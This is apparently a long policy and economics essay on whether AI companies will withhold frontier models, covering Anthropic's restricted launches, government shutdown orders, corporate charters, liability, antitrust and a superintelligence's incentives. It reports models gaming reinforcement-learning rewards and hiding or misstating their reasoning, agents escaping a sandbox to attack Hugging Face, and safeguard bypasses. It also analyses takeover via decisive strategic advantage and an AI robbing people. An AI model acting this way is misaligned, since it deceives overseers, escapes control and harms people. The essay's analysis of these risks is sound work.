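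Drugs are an attractive product for an AI company because a patent can protect the result long after rivals have caught up with the model. A trading method may stop working the week another firm discovers it, but a drug patent normally lasts 20 years from filing. Suppose a company is three months ahead and uses that time to design 50 promising drugs. It could lose its lead in April and still be earning from the drugs in the 2040s. It wouldn't have to sell anyone access to the model that designed them. (American patents do require a human inventor, which could cause trouble for a company whose model had done nearly everything.)

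Anthropic's drug programmes so far compete little with its customers. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs* reports that they focus on diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable. Anthropic can learn the drug business from such programmes, but they are weak evidence that it expects to make more from its own drugs than from selling Claude. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* presents medicine as part of the company's plan to make profits after its stock market listing, but those profits could come from sales to drug companies as well as from its own treatments.

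### Customers who fear second-best access

A company could keep selling access and still favour its own products. It might give them the newest model three months early, faster responses or fewer restrictions. Customers would find this hard to prove, because they see only the version of the model they are using.

Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, predicted in April 2026 that eventually only the makers of the most powerful models would have access to them, and everyone else would get smaller versions. He is on Cursor's board, so he was complaining about a competitor. Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 two months later seemed to some investors to confirm his fear. Developers told The Information that they worried about losing access to ordinary features. They suspected that Anthropic wanted to protect its own products, but this is unproven, and Anthropic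 said its reason for the limits was rival developers' misuse of its models.

龙玥's *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？* (2026), a Chinese account of further reporting by The Information in August, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic don't have to apply the same safety limits when a model powers their own products. Even a limit set for genuine safety reasons could therefore give them a commercial advantage. The article also reports that Cursor and Harvey, which makes legal software, have begun training their own models to reduce their dependence.

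That response could reduce sales of access even if no AI company ever withdraws a model. Once a customer has its own model for most tasks, it buys access to the supplier's model only for the hardest ones. The supplier then has less revenue to lose by competing with that customer.

### Why a company might hold back

Executives' limited attention is a good reason to expect AI companies to enter only a few industries now. If a company ran many businesses, executives trying to build the next model would also have to decide whether to settle a lawsuit over a drug or replace the head of a design division. This limit may not last long, because better AI could take over much of this work, and a superintelligence might manage a hundred businesses more easily than people manage one.

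Customers' trust could be a stronger restraint, because a company that enters one industry may frighten customers in others. Suppose Anthropic launched a product that brought in $5 billion a year, but its customers moved a tenth of their spending elsewhere in response. At its third-quarter revenue rate of $68 billion a year, Anthropic would lose $6.8 billion a year, more than the product brought in.

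Customers have not reacted that strongly so far. The drugmaker Novo Nordisk agreed in September 2026 to use Claude Science, Anthropic's tool for researchers, as Jensen (2026) reported in *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development*. Novo agreed even though Anthropic had announced its own drug programmes. EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* suggests that Anthropic's entry might worry drugmakers, but notes that the large ones have their own AI tools. Companies seem willing to buy from a competitor if its product is good and they could manage without it.

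American law offers customers little protection. Even a monopolist may often refuse to deal with competitors, as Brookings explains, and changing this would probably require a new law. The European Union's Digital Markets Act bars some large technology companies from favouring their own services, but the European Commission has decided not to extend it to generative AI. A company that withdrew its model from competitors could still face a long investigation. American courts found that Microsoft and Google had illegally maintained monopolies, but the rulings came years after the companies became dominant.

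*AI Neutrality* (2026), a policy proposal from Vanderbilt University, would forbid AI companies to discriminate unreasonably in price, speed or quality between similar users. The rule would count the company's own products as users and protect potential customers as well as existing ones. It would clearly apply to a company that gave its own coding tool a faster model than it sold to Cursor. It is less clear whether the rule would force a company to sell a model it had never offered to anyone, and courts might have to decide whether an outside business was "similarly situated" to the company's own drug laboratory.

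For now, competition probably protects customers better than the law does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received almost 90% of business spending on these models in 2025, but a coding company that lost access to one of them could switch to another or to an open-weight model. If all three wanted the same markets and adopted the same restrictions, customers could turn only to open-weight models, which would be inadequate for work that needed the very best model.

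Sam Altman has said that OpenAI won't keep its best models for itself. In the July 2026 interview that Kantrowitz quotes, he said, "I want to put that in everyone's hands," and called the concentration of power over AI "terrifying". But OpenAI's plans have changed a great deal since Altman's 2019 interview, and he could also keep his word by offering the best model only through ChatGPT. That would be fine for most of the public but wouldn't help a software company that needs API access to the model for a competing product.

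## What could keep a profitable model off the market?

A company that wants to sell a model may still hold it back because its staff think the model is too dangerous, its charter requires it to consider more than profit, or a government objects. In most of these cases the company could still use the model itself, so these restraints are more likely to stop it from selling access to its best models than from seeking profit.

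In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, after it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026 without putting it on general sale. Anthropic attributed the model's hacking ability to its programming skill, since a model that can change complex software can also find where that software breaks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* reports that the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. Every major operating system and web browser had some, according to the announcement Willison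 quotes. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in later tests Mythos took 31 minutes to write working attack code for a known flaw in the core of Windows.

An attacker needs only one flaw, but defenders have to check and repair each one, then persuade people to install the update. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start before other developers had similar models, so it set up Project Glasswing with 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised participants up to $100 million in free usage. The list price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At that price, a job that reads 500,000 tokens and writes 100,000 would have cost $25, compared with $8 on Fable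 5.2.

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was expanding Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also said that a general release would need much stronger safeguards, which Anthropic had not yet built and, as far as it knew, no other developer had either.

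A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and said its safeguards were strong enough. Work on them may have been nearly finished on 2 June, but the change was abrupt, since Anthropic had just called the problem a major challenge.

The main safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request. If a request seems to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic set the classifiers so strictly that they also block many harmless requests, but they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

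Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same model without the hacking safeguards. Its successor is still available only to approved users, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. So danger delayed the model's release to the general public by nine weeks, and it is still the reason the public can't use some of the model's abilities.

### The commercial case for caution

In his Stratechery essay, Ben Thompson compared Anthropic to the boy who cried wolf, though he added that the wolf does come in the story. Apart from the shortage of compute, he saw two business reasons to restrict Mythos. Rivals without access couldn't distil the model, and with fewer good copies on the market, Anthropic could charge more for Claude.

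The price fell by more than half when Anthropic opened the model to everyone, which is consistent with charging early buyers extra. But the free usage was worth about four million jobs of the size described above, and giving that away is odd if the aim was to charge more to customers who were willing to pay, though it could still have been a good way to win them. As for distillation, Anthropic exposed Fable 5 to copying after only nine weeks and relied on classifiers to catch the copiers.

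In April, safety and commercial advantage both favoured a restricted launch, so we can't tell from this case which would have decided the matter if they had conflicted. A better test would be a model that a company had enough compute to serve and could sell at a large profit, but withheld anyway.

### Models that employees don't want to sell

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Her Axios report of 24 November draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They told her that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want to stop training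 new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

Much of the difficulty comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests. As models become more capable, they get better at cheating to earn the reward. Researchers used to catch some of this cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

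These sources are anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. But neither company contradicted them in its published response. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Its spokesperson also said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

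How much a company reduces risk by not selling a model depends on the danger. Refusing to sell it removes most of the risk that a customer will use it to attack a power grid, although somebody could still steal it. But if the danger is that the model will do something harmful by itself, keeping it inside the company could increase the risk. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that companies often remove safeguards from the versions their own staff use. Companies may also let these models change internal code, start training runs and direct other AI systems.

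In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had not released the models responsible, so keeping them off the market would not have prevented the attack.

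A company that feared this kind of accident would also need to restrict its own use of the model, and would lose much of the model's value for research. Using the model only internally is safer in some respects than selling it, but it is also the kind of caution that requires the company to give up the least.

In one option Mills describes, the leading companies keep their strongest models to themselves and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. Something like this has already happened with research. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and anyone can read the proof.

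Some results are also too dangerous to share. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the American government first, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Criminals and spies would presumably pay a great deal for such a method, so a company that sold only its models' results would still have to turn down some profitable sales.

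### What the companies' charters require

As public benefit corporations, Anthropic and OpenAI can put the public's interests ahead of some profit without having to argue that shareholders will gain in the end. The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 lists what its directors must balance:

- the financial interests of its shareholders
- the best interests of people whom its conduct materially affects
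- its stated purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity"

The law doesn't specify how much profit a company should give up for a given reduction in risk. Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue over how directors weigh the two. A court would probably accept either a decision to withhold a profitable model or a decision to sell a risky one, as long as the directors were well informed and had no personal conflict of interest. The charter therefore permits restraint but requires little of it, and whether a company holds a model back depends mainly on who its directors are.

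Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of its directors and can remove them. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. The founders have enough votes to choose the other directors, so ordinary investors couldn't force Anthropic to sell a model it was withholding.

Mowshowitz notes, though, that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Many of them own shares, so they would lose more than the trustees if Anthropic withheld a valuable product. But if Mills's account is right, some of them are also among the people most afraid of releasing it.

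OpenAI began as a non-profit. Since a restructuring in October 2025, a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled the business through its power to appoint and remove directors. The foundation received about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. Under commitments OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general, its directors must consider only the company's mission on questions of safety and security, and a committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model.

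The committee has more direct power than Anthropic's trust, which works mainly by choosing directors. However, most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the arrangement began, so they would often be reviewing their own decisions. The foundation's wealth is also mostly in OpenAI shares, which gives it a financial interest that Anthropic's trustees don't have.

### What the companies have given up so far

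Neither structure is publicly known to have made its company give up a large amount of revenue. Anthropic's sales more than doubled in the quarter when it was restricting Mythos Preview, so any loss from the delay is hard to see.

Anthropic has made some smaller sacrifices. It requires customers of its Mythos-class models to let it keep their data for 30 days so it can investigate misuse. Mowshowitz lists this among the reasons for its slower growth in the third quarter. Anthropic also refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon then designated it a "supply-chain risk" (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Dario Amodei has said the company gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is probably one or two per cent of the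 $33 billion Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026.

Anthropic's managers have therefore been willing to lose some business over a principle, but nothing public suggests that the trust ordered them to. There is even less evidence from OpenAI, which limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners for a time in June, but did so at the government's request.

Withholding the models Mills describes could cost much more. If a new model would increase Anthropic's revenue by a fifth, each month of delay would cost about $1.1 billion in sales at the third-quarter rate, and six months would cost nearly $7 billion. The loss in profit would be smaller, because the company could use the chips for research in the meantime.

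### Rules for selling a model and rules for using it

Product safety laws usually apply when a company puts a product on the market. A carmaker, for example, can test an unapproved car on its own track. Kwon and Casper argue that AI laws have inherited this approach, and that it works badly for a model that can do valuable and risky work before anyone buys it.

In the European Union, companies must report in detail on the abilities and test results of their most capable general-purpose models when they place them on the market. If a company keeps a model internal, regulators may get only a high-level description of its safety procedures. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment at all. One argument for coverage is that the act applies to AI systems a company puts into service for its own use. A company might reply that it uses the model only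 for research, which is exempt in some circumstances. Kwon and Casper think the exemption shouldn't cover work on the company's next commercial model.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act explicitly address internal use. Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would do much less about internal use. The table follows Kwon and Casper's January 2026 reading of the rules.

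| Law or bill | If the company offers the model to outsiders | If only the company uses it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Detailed report on the model | General description of safety procedures; coverage uncertain |
| California SB 53 | Public report before release | Review before "extensive" use; confidential risk summary every quarter; 15 days to report a serious incident |
| New York RAISE Act | Public report before release | Much the same as California, but 72 hours to report a serious incident |
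| Federal bill | No release unless the developer complies | Duty to supply code, data and weights on request, but no release for officials to block |

Neither state law defines "extensive" use. Suppose ten researchers try a new model in January, a hundred use it in March, and it writes most of the company's code by June. The company could reasonably argue about when the review was due. State officials would also struggle to check the quarterly summaries, which don't have to include the underlying test data.

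These rules make it somewhat easier for a company to keep a model in-house than to sell it. The difference seems too small to determine what a company does with a model worth billions, since even a very thorough public report costs little by comparison. Secrecy is probably a stronger reason to keep a model in-house, because rivals, journalists and researchers can all test a model once it is on sale.

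The gap matters most for automated AI research, the use most likely to tempt a company to keep its best model off the market. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, lists AI that fully automates its own development among the problems the state still has to address.

### A government that can switch off a model

The American government forced Fable 5 off the market three days after it went on sale. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

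The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that Fable 5's return still depended on the Pentagon and the National Security Agency in the last few days before the controls were lifted.

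The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". A foreign bank might reasonably pay less for a model it could suddenly lose access to, so the power to impose controls could hurt sales even when no controls are in force.

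Official American policy is much milder than this. An executive order of 2 June invites developers to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order does not require developers to get a licence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

Officials finished the detailed rules on 1 August but showed them only to selected companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations then asked the White House to publish the rules. By late September, the White House also wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

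Like the EU's reporting rules, a review before release doesn't affect a company that never plans to release its model, so it gives companies another small reason to keep models internal. The June order went further by also covering Anthropic's foreign employees. A government that feared an internal model, or wanted it for itself, would have ways to reach it.

### Lawsuits and the limits of liability

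Any OpenAI user might sue the company if its product harms them. Eight state attorneys general sued it in October 2026, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. OpenAI would face far fewer such claims if it used a model only internally.

A company could still be liable for harm to outsiders. California sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face, the Los Angeles Times reported, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No customer was using the models during the attack.

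A large enough liability could lead even a company that cared only about money to hold back a profitable model. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. If selling a model would add $5 billion in profit but carry a 1% chance of an accident that bankrupted Anthropic, the expected loss would be $9.65 billion, so the owners should refuse to sell it.

But if the accident did $10 trillion of damage, the owners would still lose at most $965 billion, and other people would bear the rest. Liability therefore gives companies too little reason to prevent the largest accidents.

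### Limits that rivals would share

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

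They suggest perplexity as the yardstick, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. If that probability rises to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. He also warned that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks such as programming without making it better at predicting text. This is a serious problem because Mills's sources connect reinforcement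 learning with cheating.

The scope of a limit matters as much as how companies measure it. A limit on building models would restrict internal use as well as sales, while a limit only on releasing them would let companies keep developing stronger models for themselves, and the gap between what they own and what they sell would grow.

Antitrust law is another obstacle to companies jointly holding back a model, because an agreement among rivals not to offer better products resembles a cartel. American courts have been unsympathetic to safety as a justification. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price, even though the society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public.

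In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

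A government could avoid most of this difficulty by setting the limit itself, because companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring with each other.

### Can one company hold back alone?

Many people doubt that one cautious company can keep a profitable kind of model off the market, because a rival will soon sell something just as good. In June, Anthropic similarly expected many other developers to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company has no intention of slowing down alone.

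A company can withhold its best model despite competition, but only for a limited time. While Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview, it kept selling its Opus models, which were good enough to keep most customers. A company that is six months ahead of its rivals can withhold its best model for roughly six months before its products fall behind theirs and it starts to lose customers.

Its rivals may have their own reasons for caution. Axios reports that OpenAI also gives only approved researchers and partners unrestricted access to its models with strong hacking abilities. Like Anthropic, OpenAI is withholding its cryptographic findings. If two companies each worth $965 billion faced the gamble described above, both should refuse it, even without an agreement.

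A start-up worth $2 billion would probably accept the same 1% risk for the $5 billion, because its owners' expected loss would be only $20 million. Competition is therefore most likely to end restraint when a developer with little to lose catches up.

More developers also make it more likely that one will misjudge the danger. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that its own is safe. The chance that at least one releases its model is 41%, and with ten companies it is 65%. A company that had published its model's weights couldn't correct the mistake.

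Once a rival has released such a model, whether the others should keep waiting depends on the kind of danger. If criminals can already rent an excellent hacking model, withholding a second one does little good, and defenders might benefit from having it. If the danger is that models will escape their developers' control, each new model adds to the risk, so a cautious company still has a reason to wait. But it would now lose customers every month it waited, unless governments held its rivals to the same rule.

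## Would profit still matter to whoever controlled superintelligence?

Losing customers hurts a company only if it still needs their money, and some people doubt that the owner of a superintelligence would need it. The owner might be able to make or take whatever it wanted. Its customers might have lost the wages they used to spend on its products. Or the AI might be in charge, in which case the owner's wish for profit would hardly matter.

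### If AI could make almost anything

OpenAI's website used to warn investors that they could lose all their money and should think of an investment as something like a donation. heise online's *Investments are donations* points out that OpenAI's stated reason was that it was "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world", rather than the usual one, that the business might fail. NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* quotes the same line.

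Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from disappointed investors, so this one is weak evidence of what OpenAI expected. It doesn't seem to have deterred many investors. They had valued OpenAI at $852 billion by the time it filed confidentially for a stock market listing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. The current version of OpenAI's web page *Our structure* no longer includes the warning.

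Altman's 2019 plan to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn a return assumes that a return would still be worth having. When OpenAI (2019) announced its new structure, it likewise hoped to work out how to make money "only once we've created safe AGI".

Superintelligence could make many things nearly free and still leave others expensive. Suppose a house costs $400,000, half for the land and half for the building, and robots cut the cost of the building by 90%, to $20,000. A buyer with $400,000 to spend can then offer up to $380,000 for the land, so in a popular town the price of land will rise and use up much of the saving.

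Electricity and compute would stay scarce too. In a letter published by OpenAI (2025), Altman wrote that the company could supply far less AI than the world wanted, and that people would want more as the systems improved. Status is also scarce by nature. For example, only one person can own the original of a famous painting, however good the copies are.

As long as people want more of something than there is, they need some way to decide who gets it. A superintelligence that knew what everybody wanted might do this by rationing. But if people could swap their rations, the rations would soon work much like money.

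Abundance is a better reason to think the owner would want less money. Suppose its AI can provide everything it wants except $50 billion a year of land, power and minerals that belong to other people. The owner would have to sell $50 billion of something each year to pay for these, but might not bother to sell more. An owner that wanted ever larger data centres would never reach the point where it had no use for more money. Anthropic, which rents most of its chips, is certainly far from that point.

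### Taking instead of selling

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources that would let one project dominate the world completely. A project with such a lead could get land and minerals by threatening their owners. It would sell things only when that was more convenient than taking what it wanted.

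How likely this is depends on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom argued that if this transition takes days, the first project will probably complete it before any rival has started. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. If it takes months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

Faster research makes a short lead more important. If research ran 20 times faster than it does today, a three-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace. That would be an enormous lead in software, but it might not be enough to defeat a country with nuclear weapons. The leader would also need factories, weapons or a way to disable its rivals' weapons, and these may take longer to build than to design.

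For four years, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it didn't use them to take over the world. It had few bombs at first, a war would have killed huge numbers of people, and many Americans would have refused to support one. Bostrom thought a superintelligence might hesitate less, because it wouldn't have to hold together a coalition of people with doubts and scruples.

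A company would also have to keep its own government from stopping it. Its data centres are large and their locations are known, and in June 2026 a single American order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for everyone. Bostrom expected that a state might nationalise a project it saw nearing success, and that foreign states might try to steal the project or stop it by force. So the company would need a decisive lead before officials understood what was happening, or a lead so large that they could do nothing about it.

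An AI project could continue after a government seized it. During the Second World War, the chemical company DuPont built and ran the US government's plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. After the war, Congress gave the government a monopoly on producing nuclear material, and it didn't let private companies own reactors until 1954. Under a similar arrangement, an AI company might stop selling its best model and earn almost nothing from it, while everyone else kept using money as before.

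Until a company was strong enough to ignore governments, it would have to pay for what it wanted. It might also keep selling because suddenly turning away all its customers would attract attention. Continued sales are therefore poor evidence that no company is close to a decisive advantage.

### Who would buy if wages collapsed?

If AI did every job, most people might lose the income they now spend, so it seems companies would run out of customers, including customers for AI.

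Economic models of full automation disagree about whether wages would collapse. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh found in 2024 that wages could keep rising if people always had harder tasks to move to, but would collapse once machines could do everything. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) reaches a milder conclusion. In his model, a person's wage ends up equal to what the compute needed to do the same work could earn elsewhere. An accountant could still charge about $30 an hour if that compute could earn $30, but only 20 cents if it could earn 20 cents. Either way, the economy grows so much that wages become a tiny share of all income.

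When a customer buys a machine for $100, the whole $100 becomes somebody's income, as wages, profit, rent or tax. Total income is therefore always enough to buy everything the economy produces, even when automation shifts income away from wages. The table shows an invented economy in which output triples while pre-tax wages fall from 60 to 15.

| Who spends | Today | After full automation |
|---|---|---|
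| Workers, from their wages after tax | 45 | 15 |
| Owners of capital, on themselves | 15 | 60 |
| Governments, including payments to households | 20 | 90 |
| Firms, on new buildings and machines | 20 | 135 |
| Total | 100 | 300 |

An AI company in this economy would sell mostly to other firms, governments and rich people. Anthropic already gets most of its revenue from businesses. Firms can buy a lot from one another. For example, a mine can sell metal to a robot maker that sells robots to the mine. They will keep trading only if somebody eventually wants the result, but that could be the owners, who might want longer lives, space travel or more AI.

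The circle breaks if people receive income and neither spend it nor lend it to someone who will. If the owners in the table left 100 of their 285 idle, a third of what firms produced would go unsold, and they would cut production. Lower interest rates or more government spending could prevent this, though perhaps not quickly enough if millions of people lost their jobs within a year. OpenAI would probably lose revenue sooner than Anthropic, because it depends more on household subscriptions and on advertisers who want to reach people with money to spend.

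Governments could give households an income from AI. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would use a one-time tax to move half the stock of the biggest AI companies into a public fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). Fortune's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026) reports that 70% of Americans support making AI companies share stock with such a fund. Altman has met Sanders to discuss a public wealth fund, and Fortune (2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying the main problem would be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits".

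At recent valuations, a fund holding half of OpenAI and Anthropic would be worth about $900 billion. If the fund earned 4% a year and paid it all out, each American would get a little over $100 a year. Wages in the United States total well over $10 trillion a year, so the fund would replace almost none of them. However, if AI had taken over most work, shares in the companies that owned it would presumably be worth far more.

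Lost wages would thus greatly change the market for AI, and probably make it less stable, but there would still be buyers. They are a better reason to support redistribution than to expect companies to give up on profit.

### A superintelligence that makes its own decisions

In the discussion so far, the AI's owner decides what to do with it. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, models an AI that decides for itself whether to trade with people or rob them. The company that built the AI is one more human organisation that it might rob. Even if the AI chose to trade, it would do so for itself, and the company might make no profit.

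Thompson accepts much of what pessimists believe. He assumes an AI that places no value on human welfare and tries to get as many resources as it can. In an example he borrows from Bostrom, the AI's goal is to make paperclips, and it needs zinc that people own.

In the first version, a government can still punish the AI. The AI moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, people decide whether to punish it. Suppose unpunished theft is worth 10 to the AI, trade is worth 3, and theft followed by punishment leaves it 5 worse off. (These numbers are illustrative, as Thompson uses only symbols.) If people would lose 8 by letting the theft go and 4 by punishing it, they will punish it. The AI can foresee this, so it buys the zinc. If people would instead lose 9 by punishing it, they will put up with the theft, so the AI will steal.

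**Rival AIs.** Next, Thompson makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it equally strong rivals, each in control of its own area. People can move some of their zinc production to a rival's area. The AI can now either steal everything or "skim", which means taking a smaller amount each year so that people stay.

Suppose stealing everything gives the AI 10 this year, but people then leave and it gets only 4 in each later year. Skimming gives it 7 every year. By skimming, it gives up 3 now and gains 3 in every later year. Whether that is worthwhile depends on its patience, which economists measure with a discount factor, the value today of one unit received next year. The AI skims if

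discount factor ≥ (10 − 7) / (10 − 4) = 0.5.

An AI that values next year's zinc more than half as much as this year's will therefore leave people enough that they stay. It still pays them nothing, because taking 7 is better than gaining 3 by buying zinc.

A single AI can take as much as it likes from people who can't leave. But people who lose everything have no reason to mine more zinc than they need, so taking too much now still reduces what the AI can take later. As before, if the AI is patient, it will "tax" people rather than take everything. This follows the economist Mancur Olson's older argument that a dictator who expects to rule for a long time may do less damage than a passing bandit. The AI might even commit to a fixed tax rate, so that people could safely produce more.

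In the last version, trade on credit, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no reason to protect future production. Thompson bases this case on traders in west central Africa who dealt with bandits. People protect themselves by producing only enough zinc for their own use, which leaves the AI almost nothing to steal. It can then leave them alone or pay them in advance to produce more. If trade is worth 5 to the AI and leaving people alone is worth 4, it will pay in advance as long as it values later delivery at least 80% as much as immediate delivery.

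| Situation | What restrains the AI | What a patient AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Government can punish it | Fear of punishment | Buys the zinc |
| Rival AIs nearby | People can leave | Takes part of the zinc each year |
| One AI, with a long-term stake | People would produce less | Takes part of the zinc each year |
| One chance to take | People have produced no surplus | Pays in advance |

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't credibly punish the AI, they have nowhere else to go, and the AI cares little about the future.

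The AI pays people in only two of the four cases. In the other two it robs them moderately, so Thompson's model is more informative about whether people would survive than about whether commerce would. His result about credit also doesn't account for the possibility that an AI strong enough to steal zinc could take back its advance payment after the zinc arrived. People would be safe from this if they had been paid in food and had eaten it, but less so if they had been paid in machinery.

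Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it could keep backup copies of itself and live indefinitely. He therefore warns that training AI to care only about the short term, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could make a powerful AI more destructive.

But a long life doesn't guarantee patience. An AI that expects a newer model to replace it next year has a good reason to hurry, and so does one whose factories grow quickly. If its factories triple in size every year, a tonne of zinc today is worth three next year, which gives a discount factor of about 0.33. With that discount factor, the AI in the example above would steal everything.

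### Would people still make anything it wanted?

All of this depends on people producing something the AI wants and can't easily produce without them. Thompson expects this because comparative advantage would lead the AI to leave the mining to people and spend its thinking on something more valuable, such as designing spacecraft.

Yudkowsky's objection to Hanson, that the weaker partner's work can cost more than it is worth, applies here too. People also need land, food and energy. Suppose a mine run by people produces 100 tonnes of zinc a year, while the AI's robots could produce 500 tonnes from the same site. If the robots are cheap enough, the AI will gain more by taking over the mine than by leaving it to the miners.

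In Thompson's model, robots taking over production might raise what the AI gets in each year after it steals everything from 4 to 8. The AI would then get 10 in the first year and 8 in each later year, which is better than skimming 7 every year, so no amount of patience would make it leave people alone.

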